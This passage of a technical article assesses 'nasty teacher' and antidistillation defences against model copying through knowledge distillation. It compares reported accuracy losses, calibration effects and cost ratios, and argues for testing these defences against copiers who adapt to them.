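The benchmark includes no students distilled from normal teachers, so it can't show whether nasty training reduced the benefit of distillation, which is the criterion Jandial and colleagues use. It also omits the students' accuracy when trained on plain labels, which Ma and colleagues' test requires. However, Ye and colleagues report a score of 76.05% for a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-100 elsewhere in the paper, where they compare ways of training a single network.

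If that figure is comparable, the ResNet-18 distilled from the nasty ResNet-50 reached 78.41%, more than two points above its label-only baseline. These nasty teachers would then fail even the test that the original ones passed. However, the two parts of the paper may not use identical training, because they give different accuracies for a CMIM ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, 77.93% and 78.72%. Training the same student on labels alone, alongside the distilled ones, would settle the question.

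### Why was the harm so much milder than in 2021?

In the original experiments, distillation from a nasty ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student by 5.50 points on CIFAR-100 and that of a ShuffleNetV2 student by 13.90 points on Tiny-ImageNet. In the benchmark, these students scored only 0.35 and 1.04 points lower with ordinary distillation than with label smoothing.

Ye and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 4, whereas Ma and colleagues used 20 on both datasets. Harm grows with the student's temperature, so this probably explains much of the difference. Both groups gave the teacher's part of the loss a weight of 0.9, so that weight can't explain the difference.

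The nasty teachers were probably weaker as well. Ye and colleagues tried three values of the undermining weight ω for each network and kept the largest that lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet they used 0.001, whereas Ma and colleagues had used 0.01 in 2021. Their nasty ResNet-50 lost only 0.08 points of accuracy, compared with 1.95 for Ma and colleagues' version. An owner who insists on losing almost no accuracy may get little protection.

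Although the ResNet-50's weight on CIFAR-100 was twice the original value, the network lost only about half as much accuracy. The divergence term must have been weaker in some other way, perhaps because of its temperature. With p for the nasty network's output and q for the normal network's, Ye and colleagues' printed formula, which leaves out the temperature, is

loss = H(label, p) − ω KL(q, p)

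With this loss, training changes the logit of a wrong class k in proportion to

push on z_k = −p_k + ω (p_k − q_k) = −(1 − ω) p_k − ω q_k

This is negative for any ω between zero and one. On each image, the loss would push every wrong class down, including those that resemble the true one, and nothing would make false peaks grow. In the original method, the high temperature and the factor τ_A² let the divergence term outweigh the label term on some wrong classes.

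The printed formula may be shorthand for the original one. If it isn't, these teachers lacked the feature that is supposed to make a nasty teacher harmful. Either way, the benchmark shows that students can benefit from mildly nasty teachers at a moderate temperature, but it doesn't establish how well the same seven methods would work against the original, stronger teachers.

### What does the owner give up?

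Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that the teacher's accuracy falls by less than 1%, and in their discussion of results that it falls by at most about 2%. In their tables, the losses in the seven main comparisons range from 0.02 to 2.60 percentage points and average 1.24. Three of the seven are above one point.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
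| ResNet-50 | – | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| ResNeXt-29 | – | 1.59 | 2.60 |

Nasty training lowers accuracy more for larger teachers on both datasets that allow a comparison. This is awkward for owners, who have the most reason to protect their largest and most expensive models. On Tiny-ImageNet, a normal ResNeXt-29 scored 0.80 points higher than a normal ResNet-50. Nasty training lowered the ResNeXt-29's accuracy by more than three times that margin, to 60.21%, which is below the normal ResNet-50's 62.01%. An owner would therefore have had higher accuracy by releasing the smaller network without protection.

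The small accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, 0.57 points, raised the ResNet-18's error rate from 4.87% to 5.44%, which is about 12% more errors. Customers would notice that increase in a system that makes millions of predictions.

A nasty teacher requires a second full training run, and more if the owner doesn't know the right ω. An owner who tries three values, as in Ye and colleagues' procedure, trains one reference network and three nasty ones. After that, a nasty teacher takes no extra computation to run, whereas defences that alter each answer before the service returns it add computation to every query.

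### What do honest customers lose?

For customers who use only the top answer, the only harm is the teacher's drop in accuracy, but others use the rest of the output too. A plant identification app might show the three most likely species, and a medical system might send a case to a specialist when its confidence is low. Nasty training interferes with both uses because it is designed to change the probabilities of lower-ranked answers and can also change the confidence in the top answer as a side effect.

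Researchers usually check confidence with the expected calibration error, for which *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) gives the formula

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

We sort the N predictions into groups B_m by confidence. Each group's gap is the difference between its average confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. We then average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a group with an average confidence of 90% and 80% of its predictions correct has a gap of 10 points.

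Ye and colleagues measured this error for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.42% | 77.81% |
| Nasty | 16.47% | 77.31% |
| Label smoothing | 21.48% | 78.45% |
| CMIM | 11.24% | 78.72% |

The nasty network's stated confidence was much less reliable than the normal one's, although their accuracy differed by only half a percentage point. The size of the error doesn't show whether the nasty network was overconfident or underconfident. Its average confidence was about 94% if it was overconfident throughout, or about 61% if it was underconfident throughout. Overconfidence would lead a customer to trust bad answers, while underconfidence would lead them to check good ones unnecessarily. This is one measurement of one nasty network, and a stronger one might do worse.

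Calibration error also covers only the top class, so it misses the probabilities that nasty training is designed to distort. A customer can often correct the confidence in the top answer by adjusting the temperature, but this doesn't change the order of the classes. A teacher that ranks "truck" second and "dog" last for a cat will do so at any temperature. A more relevant check would be whether a nasty teacher, when its first answer is wrong, ranks the true class second as often as a normal network does. None of the groups that trained nasty teachers reports this.

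How much customers lose also depends on how informative the runner-up classes' probabilities were before nasty training. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) found that normal classifiers gave all the wrong classes together a probability of less than one in a million for a typical CIFAR-10 picture, and about 0.6% on CIFAR-100. In the ten-class example, the nasty network gives "truck" and "frog" 3.6% between them. Nasty training can therefore make false alternatives more visible in the ordinary output than the real ones were.

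Ullah and Khojasteh propose a defence that also distorts the lower-ranked probabilities. They argue that this harms almost only the copier, because an honest customer reads just the label. But if a service's customers need only the label, its owner could return that alone, and a copier would have only correct answers to distil. Distorting the probabilities makes sense only when customers need them, and it then misleads those customers too.

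### How much does the copier lose for each point the owner gives up?

Ullah and Khojasteh suggest dividing the accuracy that the copier's student loses because of a defence by the accuracy that the teacher loses. They measure the student's loss against the accuracy it would reach with the undefended teacher. They treat a ratio of one as the break-even point because they consider such a defence no better than deploying a worse model.

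The table applies this to three cases from Ma and colleagues' results. The last column counts the student's loss from its label-only baseline instead.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Ratio | Ratio from label-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 1.98 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 7.71 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
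| ResNeXt-29 and ResNeXt-29, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.60 | 4.68 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

All three nasty teachers reduce their students' accuracy by more than their own, though the ResNeXt-29 does so only slightly. The lowest ratio of student drop to teacher drop in the 2021 tables is 1.0, for the nasty ResNet-18 that Ma and colleagues trained against a plain CNN. That teacher lost 1.31 points of accuracy, and a ResNet-18 student distilled from it lost 1.34.

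The ratio of the student's loss in accuracy to the teacher's becomes meaningless when the teacher loses almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 4.22 points for a ResNet-18 student and by 0.02 for its nasty ResNet-18 teacher, a ratio of 211. But 0.02 points is two of the 10,000 test images, and another training run could easily turn the loss into a gain. The ratio depends just as much on the choice of student. For the nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it rises from 7.9 to about 71 when the student is MobileNetV2, whose accuracy collapsed.

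The break-even point also suits copiers without labels better than copiers with them. Without labels, a student learns the teacher's mistakes, so a worse teacher produces a worse student. With labels it may not, as Yuan and colleagues found with a barely trained teacher. Against a copier with labels, releasing a worse model might therefore lower the student's accuracy by far less than one point for each point the teacher loses, and a defence with a ratio of one would be an improvement.

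Ullah and Khojasteh mention nasty teachers only as a defence that requires retraining and the original data, and they don't test one. They adapt antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models, to classifiers. The teacher's owner keeps a small hidden network as a stand-in for the copier's student and shifts probability towards the classes that would most harm this network. Applied directly, the method gave a poor trade-off. At one setting it lowered a student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.9 points and the teacher's by 12.2, a ratio of 0.48.

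Ullah and Khojasteh's improved version, ADS-C, limits the shift for each picture so that the top class never changes, which keeps the teacher's accuracy exactly the same. Students lose up to 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. These results aren't comparable with those for nasty training, which look much worse, because the copier in the ADS-C tests has no labels, distils at a temperature of 1 and trains for only 50 epochs. ADS-C also needs two extra passes through small networks for every query.

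### What if the copier adapts?

A copier can avoid nearly all of the loss from ADS-C by training on the top answers alone, which the defence leaves unchanged. Ullah and Khojasteh trained a student this way, and it scored 47.01% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.34% for a student trained on the undefended probabilities and 29.95% for one trained on the defended probabilities. The defence therefore lowers the student's accuracy by 17.4 points only if the copier doesn't react to it. Ullah and Khojasteh accept this and say that every accurate classification service lets copiers reach the top-answer score.

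Two other papers from 2026 argue that researchers should evaluate defences against copiers who adapt to them. Both deal with language models, and their main example is antidistillation sampling, which changes the words a model picks so that its text makes poor training material.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe distillation as a contest in which the teacher may alter its outputs up to a limit and the student may then choose which outputs to concentrate on. They work out the student's best reply, which is to give each example a weight proportional to

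exp(η × value of the example)

The value estimates how much training on the example would help the student with its real task, and η sets how selective the student is. At η = 0 the student is passive and treats all examples alike.

They tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A passive student of the defended teacher solved 34% of the problems, and an adaptive student using the same outputs solved 52%. The defence lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points, the passive student's by about 23 and the adaptive student's by about 5. Ullah and Khojasteh's yardstick, the ratio of the student's loss to the teacher's, therefore falls from about 4.5 with passive students to about 1 with adaptive ones. Allouah and colleagues regard even the adaptive result as a lower bound on what a copier could achieve, because their student only reweights outputs it already has and doesn't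 choose its questions or ask new ones.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue more generally that claiming a defence works means little without specifying the attacker. They propose stating how many queries the attacker can make, how many different inputs the attacker has, and what the service lets the attacker send and see. They place no limit on what attackers do on their own computers.

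One of Libon and colleagues' examples is a simple attack on antidistillation sampling, which often leaves repetitive passages in the text. Deleting these passages before training raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported figures. They compare this to research on adversarial examples, where stronger attackers broke defences that had looked good against fixed attackers. They warn that owners and regulators may rely on protection that isn't there, and that exaggerating a defence's effectiveness could do more damage than having no defence.

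Their framework applies fairly directly to nasty teachers. The interface matters because a service may return all the probabilities, rounded probabilities or only the top class. The number of different pictures matters more than the number of queries, since a classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture. The student's temperature, the distillation weight α, the loss function and the choice to keep only the top labels all belong to the free category. Ma and colleagues varied the temperature and α one at a time, but their main tables give results for a copier who uses a single setting for each dataset and accepts whatever student it produces.

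Ye and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to an adaptive test because it covers seven methods. But it fixes the temperature at 4 for ordinary distillation, includes no students of normal teachers, and selects the best method by its test score. A stricter experiment would use nasty teachers trained with the original settings. The copier would search over methods, temperatures and values of α, choose a student using images held back from training, and report its test score only once. Running the same search with a normal teacher and with label smoothing would show how much the nasty training had lowered the student's accuracy.
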